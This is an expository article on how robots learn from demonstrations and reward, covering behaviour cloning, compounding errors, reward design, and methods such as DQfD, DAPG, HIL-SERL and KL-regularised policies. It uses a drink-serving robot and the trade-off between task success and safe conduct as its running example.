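# Teaching robots good and bad actions by imitation and feedback

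## Learning from recordings and learning from reward

Robot learning is the branch of robotics in which a machine learns its behaviour from data instead of following movements that an engineer programmed. The two main kinds of data are recordings of somebody doing the task and attempts at the task that are each scored with a number. Imitation learning trains the robot to do what the recordings show, while reinforcement learning trains it to score higher. Many current systems use both methods.

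A one-armed robot that serves a hot drink to a seated person has to pick up a full mug, carry it across a room and put it down where the person can reach it. Most people could show a robot how to do this, but few could write down the rules, starting with how hard to squeeze the mug. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, uses almost the same example, the right grip on a wet cup, to illustrate behaviour that is easier to demonstrate than to specify.

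Teaching robots from recordings is an old idea. In 1988 Dean Pomerleau trained ALVINN, a small neural network, to steer a van from recordings of human driving. He noticed a problem that still exists today, which is that a competent driver stays near the middle of the road, so the recordings held no examples of getting back to it. In 1997 Christopher Atkeson and Stefan Schaal recorded a person swinging a pendulum and used the recording to teach a robot arm. Pieter Abbeel, Adam Coates and Andrew Ng later taught a model helicopter aerobatics from expert flights. The main change since then is scale. *LeRobot* (2026), which describes an open-source software library for robot learning, notes that developers increasingly build general-purpose robot models by copying demonstrations, with far more data and computing power than before. The result is usually a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large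 network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot actions.

### Copying a demonstration

A policy is the learned rule that picks the robot's next action. The policy π(a | o) gives the probability of an action a, such as a small arm movement or a change in grip, given an observation o, such as camera images and joint positions. A demonstration is a recording of a person or another controller doing the task, stored as a sequence of observations, each with the action that followed it. For the drink robot, a person might produce a demonstration by steering the arm by remote control.

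Behaviour cloning turns these recordings into an ordinary prediction problem, with the observation as the question and the recorded action as the correct answer. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, give the simplest version. Training looks for the policy that maximises

Σ log π(aₜ | oₜ)

where the sum runs over every recorded step t. A policy that gives the recorded action a probability of 0.9 earns log 0.9, about −0.1, for that step. A policy that gives it 0.1 earns about −2.3. Training therefore moves probability toward whatever the demonstrator did. (Motor commands are continuous, so in practice the probability is a probability density.) The robot need not move at all while this goes on, and nobody has to define a good serving.

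### Reward, value and advantage

A reward is a number that scores a step or an outcome. The drink robot might receive 1 when the mug stands upright and full within the person's reach, and 0 at every other step. The return is the total over one attempt:

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

Many formulations also multiply each reward by a discount factor that shrinks with time, so that early rewards count for more. Reinforcement learning seeks the policy with the highest expected return, which is an average over possible attempts because the same policy will not produce the same attempt twice.

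A single number at the end of an attempt is thin feedback on the hundreds of movements that led to it. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook, describe the difficulty as one of credit assignment: which actions earned the result? The standard answer uses an estimate of how well things are going at each moment. The value function is the expected total of the rewards still to come if the robot carries on under its current policy:

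V(oₜ) = E[rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₙ]

Q(o, a) is the same expectation with the next action fixed at a. The advantage is the difference between them, or how much better an action turns out than the policy's average in the same situation:

A(o, a) = Q(o, a) − V(o)

In an invented example, the robot has a loose grip on the mug. It tightens its grip with probability 0.6 and then serves the drink 80% of the time. It lifts at once with probability 0.4 and then succeeds 30% of the time. The value of the situation is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. Tightening has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2 and lifting has an advantage of 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, although neither action has brought any reward yet.

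Nobody can replay one moment often enough to measure Q directly, so *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, estimates the advantage from a single recording. The estimate is the sum of the rewards over the next few steps, plus the value of the situation at the end of those steps, minus the value at the start. If the value was 0.6 before a movement and 0.45 just after it, with no reward in between, the movement's estimated advantage is −0.15. In a failed attempt plotted in the paper, the estimated value drops at the robot's mistakes. This attempt was chosen as an illustration and doesn't measure the method's accuracy, but it shows how one judgement of a whole attempt can be turned into a judgement of each part.

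Both kinds of learning can be done offline, from a fixed set of recordings, or online, with new behaviour gathered during training. For imitation, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) distinguishes an offline learner, which has only the expert's logged runs, from an online learner, which acts for itself and can ask the expert what to do in each situation it reaches. Amin and colleagues use an approach between the two. They collect a batch of rollouts, which are recordings of the robot acting under its own policy, train on everything gathered so far, and repeat. Training for a long time on the same data can move a policy far from anything the data supports, so engineers commonly keep it close to a reference policy, the behaviour that produced the data.

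### How small errors compound

*Physical AI* warns that a policy can predict the recorded actions very accurately and still fail when it runs, because a small error can lead to situations that the recordings don't cover. Suppose the policy closes the gripper a centimetre too high on a mug. No demonstrator ever held the mug there, so the next camera image resembles nothing in the recordings, and the next action is less reliable than the last. The mug then tilts, and the robot is carrying it in another way that no demonstrator did.

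Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state how bad this can get. Let ε be the probability that the policy departs from the expert's action, measured in situations the expert visits. Let the task last T steps, with each step costing between 0 and 1. Then

cost of the copy ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

A first error can happen at any of T steps, with a probability of about ε each time, and the copy may then be lost for all the remaining steps, of which there are at most T. With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the extra cost can be as high as 10, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound. Compounding on this scale can occur. In a sequence-prediction problem cited by Ross and colleagues, the exact formula for the expected number of mistakes gives about 4.7 for the same error rate and number of steps.

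The effect of a mistake depends on how easily it can be corrected. Ross and colleagues also consider a policy with error rate ε in the situations it reaches. If one mistake adds at most u to the cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, the extra cost over a task of T steps is at most uTε. A slightly crooked grip adds only a step or two, but dropping a mug on the floor ruins the rest of the task, so u is close to T and the bound again grows with the square of T. Their algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), aims to reduce errors in the situations the policy reaches. It lets the policy act, collects the expert's answer for each situation the policy gets into, adds those answers to the dataset and retrains.

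Foster and colleagues later proved that cloning with the log-probability objective above can avoid a loss that grows with the square of the number of steps. Their simplest result assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and that a single policy used at every time step can represent that expert. The loss then grows only in proportion to the number of steps, and it does not grow at all if the total reward stays within a fixed range. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copies' loss was no greater on long runs than on short ones.

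In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) reply that such guarantees require a kind of accuracy that can't be achieved when actions are continuous, as a robot's are. They construct systems in which disturbances die away on their own and the expert is smooth and predictable. They prove that even in these systems, any smooth and deterministic copy can suffer an error that grows exponentially with the length of the task. The proof uses two systems that can't be told apart from the recordings, where the expert behaviour that stabilises one destabilises the other. Offline reinforcement learning on the same expert data does not avoid the problem. This worst-case result shows that such systems exist, but not that a robot handling a mug of tea is one of them, and the walker in the tests by Foster and colleagues also had continuous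 actions.

Two common techniques reduce the problem. Action chunking means predicting several actions from one observation and carrying them out without looking again. Diffusion policies generate an action by gradually refining random noise. Simchowitz and colleagues found that, on their hard example, a diffusion policy accumulated less error than plain regression, and chunking reduced the error further. Why chunking works is not fully clear. Lazzati and colleagues tested it on 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. They found that a policy predicting one action at a time, from a slightly out-of-date observation, did as well as chunking or better, so making fewer decisions cannot be the explanation.

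The other remedy is to vary the demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning avoids most of the compounding of errors when the demonstrations spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. For the drink robot, that would mean recordings that start from awkward grips and tilted mugs as well as tidy ones.

### Good and bad recordings alike

Behaviour cloning's second weakness is that its objective does not depend on whether the recorded action was good. This would be a problem even if errors never compounded.

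Suppose that in 80 of 100 recordings of the drink being served, the operator carries the mug around the person's chair, and in the other 20 the operator reaches across the person's lap. If p is the probability of going around, the objective for this choice is 80 log p + 20 log(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.8. A perfectly trained copy will therefore reach across the lap in one serving out of five. Another thousand recordings in the same proportion would only make the estimate of p more precise.

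Experiments with real operators show the effect in a milder form. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) compares policies trained on demonstrations from two pairs of remote operators, whom the dataset's creators had labelled "Better" and "Worse". On one simulated task with a 25-second limit, it took 1.55 times as many demonstrations from the Worse operators to match the success rate of policies trained on the Better operators' demonstrations. With a 100-second limit the ratio fell to 1.11, so most of the gap arose because the Worse operators, and the policies that copied them, were slower.

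Imitation can teach a robot a dangerous fault in the same way it teaches a small one, such as slow serving. *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes the usual practice as discarding the worst recordings and training on a weighted mixture of the rest, and objects that this mixture teaches the harmful parts along with the useful ones. Large shared datasets make the problem more pressing because, as *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) points out, work that trains on them assumes the demonstrations are worth imitating. Amin and colleagues write that a policy trained by imitation can at best perform as well as its data, and give this as a reason for adding reward.

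### Trial, error and loopholes

Reward appears to solve both problems, but used alone it creates others that are at least as serious. A robot that learns from its own attempts gets plenty of practice with crooked grips, and a spill scores lower than a clean serving.

The first is the amount of trial and error. A robot that starts from random movements and gets a reward of 1 only for a served drink will get 0 on almost every attempt, so it cannot tell which attempt came closest. It also has to try actions whose results it cannot predict, and some of these can cause burns if the drink is hot. After each failure, someone must refill the mug and mop the floor. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2024), a survey of real-world successes, found far fewer robots that had learned on the physical machine than robots that had learned in simulation and transferred directly. People still had to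 handle resets and safety when robots learned on the physical machine.

A robot can fail in simulation without causing real damage, and Gammelli and colleagues recommend reinforcement learning where a good simulator exists. Sloshing liquid and a person who suddenly leans forward are hard to simulate well. Learning on real robots has also advanced since that survey. The system that Amin and colleagues built improved with practice on physical machines and made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight. But it began with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, so it supports combining demonstrations with reward, rather than using reward alone.

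The second difficulty is writing the reward. To give the drink robot more guidance, a designer might give it a reward of 0.1 for every second that the mug is within 20 centimetres of the person's hand, plus 1 for releasing the mug on the table. A robot that hovers beside the hand for 30 seconds scores 3 before releasing the mug, while one that sets it down promptly scores little more than 1. The reward as written therefore favours keeping the person waiting for the drink. If the designer responds by subtracting reward for each second taken, the highest-scoring behaviour may be to rush hot liquid toward the person.

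*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He, 2021) describes how designers normally choose a reward, eventually meet a case in which it encourages the wrong behaviour, revise it, and repeat the process. The paper proposes searching for such cases during development so that designers find them earlier. In a simplified driving task, this improved the car's behaviour in unfamiliar settings sooner, though the designer still has to recognise bad behaviour when it appears.

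### Success and conduct

So far "good" has mostly meant that the drink arrives, but the person in the chair would also use the word for how it arrives. Task success is whether the robot did what it was asked to do, and conduct is whether it behaved acceptably along the way. A norm is a standard of acceptable conduct that applies whether or not the task succeeds. A robot can complete the task and still behave badly, for example by swinging a full mug past someone's face before setting it neatly on the table. If it instead finds the mug too full to carry safely, leaves it on the counter and reports the problem, it has behaved well even though the drink never arrived.

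Robot-learning experiments usually measure the first of these. Lazzati and colleagues score a policy by its probability of reaching a successful state before time runs out, and Amin and colleagues derive the reward from the outcome of each attempt. By either measure, the swing past the face counts as a success. Any label, meaning a mark that rates how good or bad recorded behaviour was, can introduce the same ambiguity. Labelling that recording a "success" is accurate, but a robot trained on it also learns the swing.

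The standard mathematics has one place where conduct might go. Kroemer, Niekum and Konidaris (2020), in *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation*, write the reward for a task as

R = G − C

where G rewards the goal of that particular task and C is a background cost shared by a whole family of tasks. A designer could put reaching across a person's lap into C. But subtraction sets a price, and a price can be worth paying. Let a served drink earn 1 and reaching across cost 0.2. If the robot succeeds 60% of the time by going around the chair and 90% of the time by reaching across, then reaching across is the better policy, at 0.7 against 0.6. A charge of 0.4 would reverse the result here, and a task with a larger reward would reverse it back. Someone who thinks a robot should never pass a hot drink over a person's lap has no finite number to enter for C.

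## Training one policy on demonstrations and reward together

Recorded demonstrations offer another way to keep the drink robot from reaching across somebody's lap. If every demonstrator carried the mug around the chair, training can hold the robot to that route while reward improves its grip and balance. How firmly training holds the robot to the route depends on how the algorithm combines the demonstrations and the reward. Researchers worked out most of the basic ways to combine them between 2016 and 2018. Current systems rarely use those early algorithms unchanged, but they reuse many of their parts.

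### Copying first and practising afterwards

The simplest way to combine the two kinds of training is to run them one after the other. Behaviour cloning on the demonstrations first produces a policy that succeeds some of the time. The robot, or a simulated copy of it, then practises with that policy, and reinforcement learning adjusts the same network to raise the expected return. Starting from the cloned policy lets the robot skip the stage where almost every attempt scores 0.

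Switching from cloning to reinforcement learning can destroy the cloned skill. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) tried the switch on a simulated arm that stacks blocks, using 100 demonstrations recorded in virtual reality. Their reinforcement learning used two networks, an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates Q, the total reward to expect after a given action. Cloning had trained the actor but not the critic, so the first updates pushed the actor in meaningless directions and erased the cloned skill. The final policy did no better than cloning alone, with 65% success at stacking two blocks and 1% at stacking three.

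Developers still train VLAs in this order, with changes that avoid the problem. *Z-1* (2026), by the Zioneer Robot Team, starts from 1,199 public demonstrations of simulated kitchen tasks and then practises without any critic. The robot makes a group of attempts at the same task, and the algorithm compares each attempt's return with the rest of the group:

advantage of an attempt = (its return − group average) / group standard deviation

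If one attempt in four succeeds, with a return of 1, it gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure gets about −0.6. The resulting policies averaged 80.6% success over 24 tasks, 13.2 percentage points above the cloned policies they started from. All of this happened in simulation, where a kitchen can be reset as often as needed. *Z-1* limits how far each update can move the policy, but it has no term that keeps the policy near the original clone, so many small updates can move it far away.

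### Keeping the demonstrations in memory

Two-stage training uses the demonstrations once and then drops them. Some reinforcement-learning algorithms can instead learn from any recorded step, whoever produced it. They store steps in a replay memory and train on samples from it, so demonstrations can go into the same memory.

*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) introduced DQfD, an algorithm that learns from both demonstrations and reward, and tested it on Atari games. DQfD first trains a Q-network on human play alone, then lets the network play and adds its games to the memory that holds the demonstrations. New games eventually overwrite the network's older ones, but the demonstrations are kept permanently.

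Putting demonstrations in the memory is not enough by itself. The recordings contain only the actions that the player took, so the network's estimates for all the other actions are arbitrary. Q-learning sets the value of a situation by the best action available there, and the best-looking action may be one that nobody tried and the network happens to overrate. DQfD deals with this by adding a loss that holds the other actions down:

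loss = max over a of [Q(o, a) + m(a)] − Q(o, recorded action)

The margin m(a) is 0 for the recorded action and positive for every other. Suppose the recorded action has an estimated value of 0.6, an untried action has an estimate of 0.9 that no data supports, and the margin is 0.2. The loss is (0.9 + 0.2) − 0.6 = 0.5, and it reaches zero only when the untried action's estimate is at least 0.2 below the recorded action's. Two further losses make the estimates agree with the rewards that followed, one over a single step and the other over ten. A fourth keeps the network's weights small so that the network doesn't memorise a small dataset.

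Over the first million steps, DQfD scored higher than the same kind of learner without demonstrations in 41 of 42 games. The other learner needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. Nair and colleagues object that the margin loss can make it impossible to improve on the demonstrator. DQfD did beat the best human demonstration in 14 of the games, but it stayed below that level in most games. A robot arm has a continuous range of actions, unlike the short list available in Atari games.

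### Adding a copying term to the reward objective

Another option is to train for reward and imitation in the same update. Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, did this for a simulated hand with 24 joints. Their algorithm, DAPG (demonstration augmented policy gradient), begins with cloning. Each later round moves the policy so as to increase

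Σ A(o, a) log π(a | o) + w Σ log π(a | o)

The first sum runs over the robot's own recent steps and makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. The second is the behaviour-cloning objective over the demonstrations. Its weight in round k is

w = 0.1 × 0.95ᵏ × (largest advantage in the latest batch)

so that the demonstrations matter most at the start. By round 50 the factor in front of the advantage has fallen from 0.1 to about 0.008. The reason for keeping the copying term at all, after cloning has already used the demonstrations, is that different parts of a recording become useful at different times. The cloned hand could often pick up a hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. Once practice had made the grasp reliable, the later part of each recording became relevant.

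With 25 demonstrations per task, DAPG reached 90% success after the equivalent of 3 to 6 hours of robot time. Training on reward alone took 16 to 98 hours, even with a more detailed reward. The speed-up ranged from about 3.5 times for opening a door to 29 times for turning a pen in the hand. The pen result is less impressive because its demonstrations came from a policy that reinforcement learning had already trained at length, since people could not demonstrate the task well in virtual reality. *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) later showed that the same method sped up learning on physical robot hands.

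The demonstrations also affected how the hand moved. Rajeswaran and colleagues show a hand trained on reward alone picking up an object with its fingers in what they call a "socially unacceptable" position. Policies trained with demonstrations moved in a more human way, although the reward included nothing about the manner of movement. This judgement came from watching the videos and was not measured, but it is an early sign that demonstrations can teach a policy some conduct that remains while reward improves it.

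A fading weight assumes that the demonstrations become less useful everywhere at the same rate. Nair and colleagues replaced this assumption with a test on each recorded step, now known as the Q-filter. Their copying loss is the squared distance between the actor's action and the recorded one, and it counts only where

Q(o, recorded action) > Q(o, actor's action)

If the critic rates a recorded grip at 0.7 and the actor's own grip at 0.5, training pulls the actor toward the recording. Once the critic rates the actor's grip at 0.8, the pull stops for that step but continues for others. This should reduce the harm from clumsy demonstrations.

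The full method, which also kept demonstrations in a replay memory, succeeded 99% of the time at stacking three blocks, while training on reward alone never succeeded. Taller towers were harder, and the success rate for six blocks was only 32% in a single training run, with help from practice attempts that started partway through a demonstration. The filter sped up learning on three blocks but gave mixed results on longer tasks. Because it relies on the critic's estimates, it will discard a better demonstration when the critic overrates the actor's action.

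### Rewarding resemblance

In the methods so far, reward measures task performance and a separate term handles imitation. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, instead rewards the robot for resembling the demonstrator. A second network learns to tell the demonstrator's steps from the robot's, and the robot receives more reward for steps that this network cannot distinguish from the demonstrator's. Hester and colleagues describe methods of this family as a zero-sum game in which the learner chooses a policy and an adversary chooses the reward. Unlike ordinary cloning, GAIL gives the robot feedback in the situations it reaches, because the robot has to act to receive reward.

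As Hester and colleagues point out, such methods only imitate, and they take no account of whether the task succeeded. A hybrid adds the two scores:

reward = w × task success + (1 − w) × resemblance

If both scores run from 0 to 1 and w is 0.5, a robot that serves the drink but moves as no person would gets the same total as one that moves exactly like a demonstrator but never lets go of the mug. The designer must decide which failure is worse and set w accordingly.

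Robotics teams in 2026 mostly combine demonstrations and reward in repeated rounds of practice and retraining, as Amin and colleagues did. In *Value as Memory* (2026), for example, the policy starts from successful demonstrations, and each round adds rollouts and human interventions to the data. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) lists several recent systems for VLAs, including ConRFT, which combines behaviour cloning with Q-learning much as the 2017 methods did.

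### The common form

Most of these methods can be understood as versions of one problem: get as much reward as possible without moving too far from the reference policy. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(a | o) log [π(a | o) / π_ref(a | o)]

which is 0 when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. For a single situation, training then looks for the policy that maximises

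Σ π(a | o) A(o, a) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The number β sets the size of the penalty for departing from the reference. This objective is also standard for language models, and *Advantage Matching* (2026), a paper on those models, writes it for a whole sequence of actions by subtracting the divergence at every step. The Q-values then have to include later penalties as well as later rewards.

The best policy has an exact formula. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another can't help, so every action must offer the same gain per unit of added probability. Differentiating the objective gives that gain, and the condition is

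A(o, a) − β log [π(a | o) / π_ref(a | o)] − β = the same constant for every action

Solving for π gives

π(a | o) = π_ref(a | o) × exp(A(o, a) / β) / Z(o)

where Z(o) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Advantage Matching* notes that for any β above 0 this solution is unique. Using Q instead of the advantage would give the same policy. As *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) explains, the two differ by the value of the situation, which is the same for every action and cancels when Z is computed. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reaches a version without Z, by defining the value of the situation as β log Z. The advantage in that version is a different quantity from the ordinary one used here.

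Suppose the drink robot can grip the mug by its handle, around its body or by its rim. Demonstrators did so with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Let the advantages be 0, +1 and −3, on a reward scale where a spill costs several points. (Their average under the reference policy is 0.3 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0, as the definition of advantage requires.) At β = 1 the three products are

0.6 × e⁰ = 0.600
0.3 × e¹ = 0.815
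0.1 × e⁻³ = 0.005

They add up to 1.420, and dividing each by that sum gives the new policy. At β = 0.25 the exponents are four times as large.

| Grip | Reference probability | Advantage | New probability, β = 1 | New probability, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle | 0.6 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Body | 0.3 | +1 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Rim | 0.1 | −3 | 0.004 | about 0 |

With the higher β, the robot still often uses the handle because demonstrators preferred it. With the lower β, it almost always takes the grip with the highest advantage. The probability of the rim grip never reaches zero. At β = 1, the robot still uses it in about one serving out of 285, which may be tolerable for a clumsy grip but not for an action that could scald someone.

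### Actions that nobody demonstrated

A fourth grip, with the mug cradled from underneath, appears in no demonstration, so its reference probability is 0. Multiplying that by exp(A / β) still gives 0, however large the advantage A is and however far β is lowered. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) describes the limit as β approaches 0, where the method becomes ordinary reward maximisation, but only over actions with a reference probability above zero.

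This is the infinite penalty that a designer could not write into the reward. If the reference policy gives no probability to passing a hot mug over a person's lap, no amount of reward can make the trained policy choose that movement. The same restriction protects the robot from mistakes in its own value estimates. In *Beyond Imitation*, Giridhar, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) compared ways of proposing actions for a critic to choose from on ten long simulated tasks. Proposals from a cloned policy led to 93% success. Adding jagged random noise to the clone's action led to 89.5%, slightly below the clone with no critic. They attribute the drop to movements unlike anything in the critic's training data, some of which the critic badly overrated.

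But the zero also keeps the robot from discovering better actions that the demonstrations lack. If no recording shows the mug being cradled, the robot will never find that grip, even if it is the safest. If no recording shows a recovery from a crooked grip, the robot cannot learn one from reward. A designer who wants to block bad actions without losing good ones has to hope that the demonstrators left out only bad ones.

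The protection is also weaker in practice than in the formula, because neural-network policies seldom give an action a probability of exactly zero. For example, suppose an action has a reference probability of one in a million and an advantage of +3, while everything else has an advantage near 0. At β = 0.2, the formula multiplies the action's probability by e¹⁵, about 3.3 million, before normalization, and the robot chooses it about 77% of the time. A very rare action can therefore become the usual one if its estimated advantage is large enough, even if the estimate is wrong. The restriction also covers only one movement at a time, so a series of familiar movements can still produce a path that no demonstrator took.

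A copying term like the one in DAPG gives no such guarantee even in theory. It penalises the policy for giving too little probability to recorded actions, while the KL penalty above penalises it for taking unrecorded ones. In the grip example, if the cradling grip has an advantage of +2 and a copying term of weight 1 replaces the KL penalty, the best policy gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.02 to the three demonstrated grips and 0.38 to cradling. The robot can therefore discover something better than the demonstrations, but it can equally discover a loophole. The two penalties look alike in a description of an algorithm, but the choice between them considerably affects how the robot behaves.

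### HIL-SERL

The early results came mainly from simulation and games. The strongest evidence from physical robots starts with HIL-SERL (Human-in-the-Loop Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning). In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested it on tasks such as plugging memory into a motherboard, assembling a shelf and flipping an object in a pan.

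An operator first records examples of finished and unfinished work to train a classifier, which assigns a reward of 1 to camera images that show success and 0 to all others. The operator then usually records 20 to 30 demonstrations. During practice, half the steps in every training batch come from a memory of demonstrations and half from a memory of the robot's own experience. A person watches and takes over when the robot gets stuck, and those interventions go into both memories.

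The policy maximises the critic's estimate plus a bonus for varied actions, with no term that rewards resembling the demonstrators. *Advantage Matching* identifies this objective as the special case where the reference policy is uniform. Demonstrations influence the robot only through the critic, which learns from them what leads to success. The policy is therefore free to improve, but it assigns no action zero probability, so it doesn't rule out actions that could hurt someone. A separate low-level controller limits the robot's movements in tasks that involve contact.

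Most tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, and fitting a timing belt took 6. The trained policies succeeded in every evaluation trial, usually 100 per task. The imitation policies had an average success rate of 49.7%. For most tasks, they received the same number of practice episodes and a similar number of human corrections, but were trained to copy actions instead of to earn reward. The policies trained with reward were also faster, finishing in 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 9.6 for the imitation policies.

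Luo and colleagues also ran older ways of combining the signals on three of the tasks:

| Method | Memory insertion | Dashboard assembly | Object flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 12% | 35% | 46% |
| DAPG | 8% | 18% | 72% |
| Residual reinforcement learning | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| HIL-SERL without corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

They argue that DAPG does badly because it ties the robot to demonstrations that aren't good enough. This is plausible, and the DAPG scores for the first two tasks are close to those for cloning. But the older methods started from 200 demonstrations and got no corrections during practice. When HIL-SERL also had 200 demonstrations and no corrections, it failed completely at the dashboard task. The corrections therefore explain much of the gap, and the table can't show how much of the rest comes from a looser tie to the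 demonstrations. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, the robot scored 0% on all three tasks.

Other teams still use this system as a baseline. In September 2026, *ReF-HIL* (2026) reran it on a different robot arm with five new tasks. Its tests, like those of Luo and colleagues, measure success, speed and the amount of human help, but reveal little about how the robot behaves around people. Learning to work twice as fast makes a robot more useful on a motherboard, but may not when it is handling a full mug of tea.

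### Small corrections to a cloned policy

HIL-SERL trains a small network for each task. A VLA has billions of parameters, and changing all of them by trial and error is expensive and can damage skills it already has. Residual reinforcement learning leaves the cloned policy frozen and trains a small second policy to adjust its output:

action taken = action from the cloned policy + correction

If the clone closes the gripper a centimetre too high on the mug, the second policy only has to learn to lower it. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL*, applied this to VLAs and capped the size of the correction. In their simulated tests, a high cap made the robot stray and perform worse early on, while a low one kept it from exploring enough. Like the KL penalty, the cap ties the robot to its demonstrations, but it permits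 actions the clone gives no probability, as long as they are close to one the clone would take.

The second half of the method teaches the VLA the new skill. The frozen VLA acts for a random number of steps, the corrected policy takes over, and the recording continues until the task succeeds. The VLA then trains on these recordings by ordinary behaviour cloning. Because the VLA acts first, its early steps lead into its typical mistakes, and the data include recoveries from them.

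On a real arm, starting from 200 human demonstrations, the corrected policy reached 100% success on two tasks within two hours of practice, without interventions. Xiao and colleagues also compared VLAs trained on different data. All of them inserted a peg in 30 out of 30 trials. In picking up a cube, the VLA trained on the new recordings succeeded in 30 out of 30 trials, while the one trained on human data succeeded in 10. A VLA trained on recordings from a reinforcement-learning policy that had practised without the VLA's guidance succeeded in 16. The weaker versions often pushed the cube into a corner and jammed the gripper there, a situation missing from both the human demonstrations and the unguided recordings. This is the problem of compounding errors from the previous section, and practice that started from the robot's own errors fixed it.

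Human demonstrations gave better results than the method on long simulated tasks made up of several skills. On a separate set of four simulated tasks, the average rose from 71.8% to 96.6%. The paper's abstract reports a gain of "over 50%", which matches only the task with the largest gain.

Residual learning scored 0% on two tasks in the tests by Luo and colleagues, which seems to conflict with these results. The clones it started from were weak on exactly those two tasks, and this is the most likely explanation, because small corrections can only repair a policy that already nearly works.

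### Q-Planning

Giridhar and colleagues go further and leave the policy's output alone as well. In Q-Planning, the frozen clone proposes 32 or 64 short sequences of movement, a critic scores each one, and the robot carries out their weighted average. The weights are proportional to

exp(Q / λ)

This applies the formula for the best policy almost directly. Drawing proposals from the clone provides the reference probabilities, the exponential adjusts them for value, and λ takes the place of β.

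Only the critic learns from practice. A person resets the scene and marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The critic can use failures because a recording of a dropped cup is good evidence about the value of the movements before the drop, even though the policy should not copy it.

In August 2026 they reported results for two tasks on a real two-armed robot, each starting from 100 demonstrations and followed by five rounds of 20 attempts. With Q-Planning, success at stacking cups rose from 40% to 90%, and success at sliding a card into a wallet rose from 25% to 80%. Retraining the clone only on its own successes reached just 55% and 30%. The Q-Planning percentages come from the same 20 attempts that supplied each round's training data, so 90% means 18 successes out of 20. The sample is small, but the difference from the baseline is large.

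Before any practice, choosing among proposals with a critic trained only on demonstrations had already raised the two scores to 65% and 40%. Part of that first gain may have come from averaging the proposals. With the paper's standard setting of λ = 1 and Q between 0 and 1, a proposal rated certain to succeed gets at most 2.7 times the weight of one rated hopeless. A comparison with an unweighted average would show how much averaging contributed. Averaging can't explain the later rise, because only the critic changed between rounds.

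Averaging has a possible drawback for a robot near people. If half the proposals pass to the left of a chair and half to the right, their average goes straight at it. This did no visible harm in the tests. Averaging scored 99% on the long simulated tasks, compared with 95% for picking the single best proposal, but those tasks did not include a person in the robot's way.

Giridhar and colleagues say the main limit is that the planner can't select a behaviour the clone has practically no chance of producing. The method therefore can't solve tasks on which the clone never succeeds.

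### When demonstrations and reward disagree

Demonstrations and reward often push the policy toward the same actions, and then their relative weight affects little besides how fast it learns. The difficult cases are those where the policy can't follow one without ignoring the other.

Demonstrations are sometimes a worse guide than reward, for example when the operator was slow. HIL-SERL achieved shorter times by letting reward override the demonstrations. Reward can also mislead the robot. When Nair and colleagues rewarded a block-stacking robot for each block in place and removed the copying loss, it placed one block and then stopped, because adding another might have knocked down the block it had already been rewarded for. With the copying loss restored, the robot kept building, whereas an algorithm that always followed the signal with the higher score would have stopped after one block.

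There is no general rule for the weight, and published methods choose it differently. Nair and colleagues fixed two constants by hand and used the critic to switch the copying on and off. In DQfD, the mix depends mostly on the replay memory, which samples steps more often if the network predicted their value badly and gives demonstrations a small sampling bonus. HIL-SERL takes half of each batch from its demonstration memory. Xiao and colleagues tuned the cap on corrections and recommend 0.5 for one simulated benchmark and 0.1 for another, so a setting that works for one set of tasks may not work for another.

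Part of the trouble is that the effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. A and β appear in the formula only as the ratio A / β, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. DAPG avoids this by multiplying its copying weight by the largest advantage in the batch. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that their results did not depend much on DAPG's two remaining constants.

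In all these experiments, the developers judged the settings mainly by success and speed. This can go wrong when conduct also matters. The robot in the earlier example succeeds 60% of the time by going around the chair and 90% of the time by reaching across the person's lap. If 99% of the demonstrations go around, and we treat the route as a single choice, the formula gives the following results.

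| β | Probability of reaching across | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 65% |
| 0.05 | 80% | 84% |

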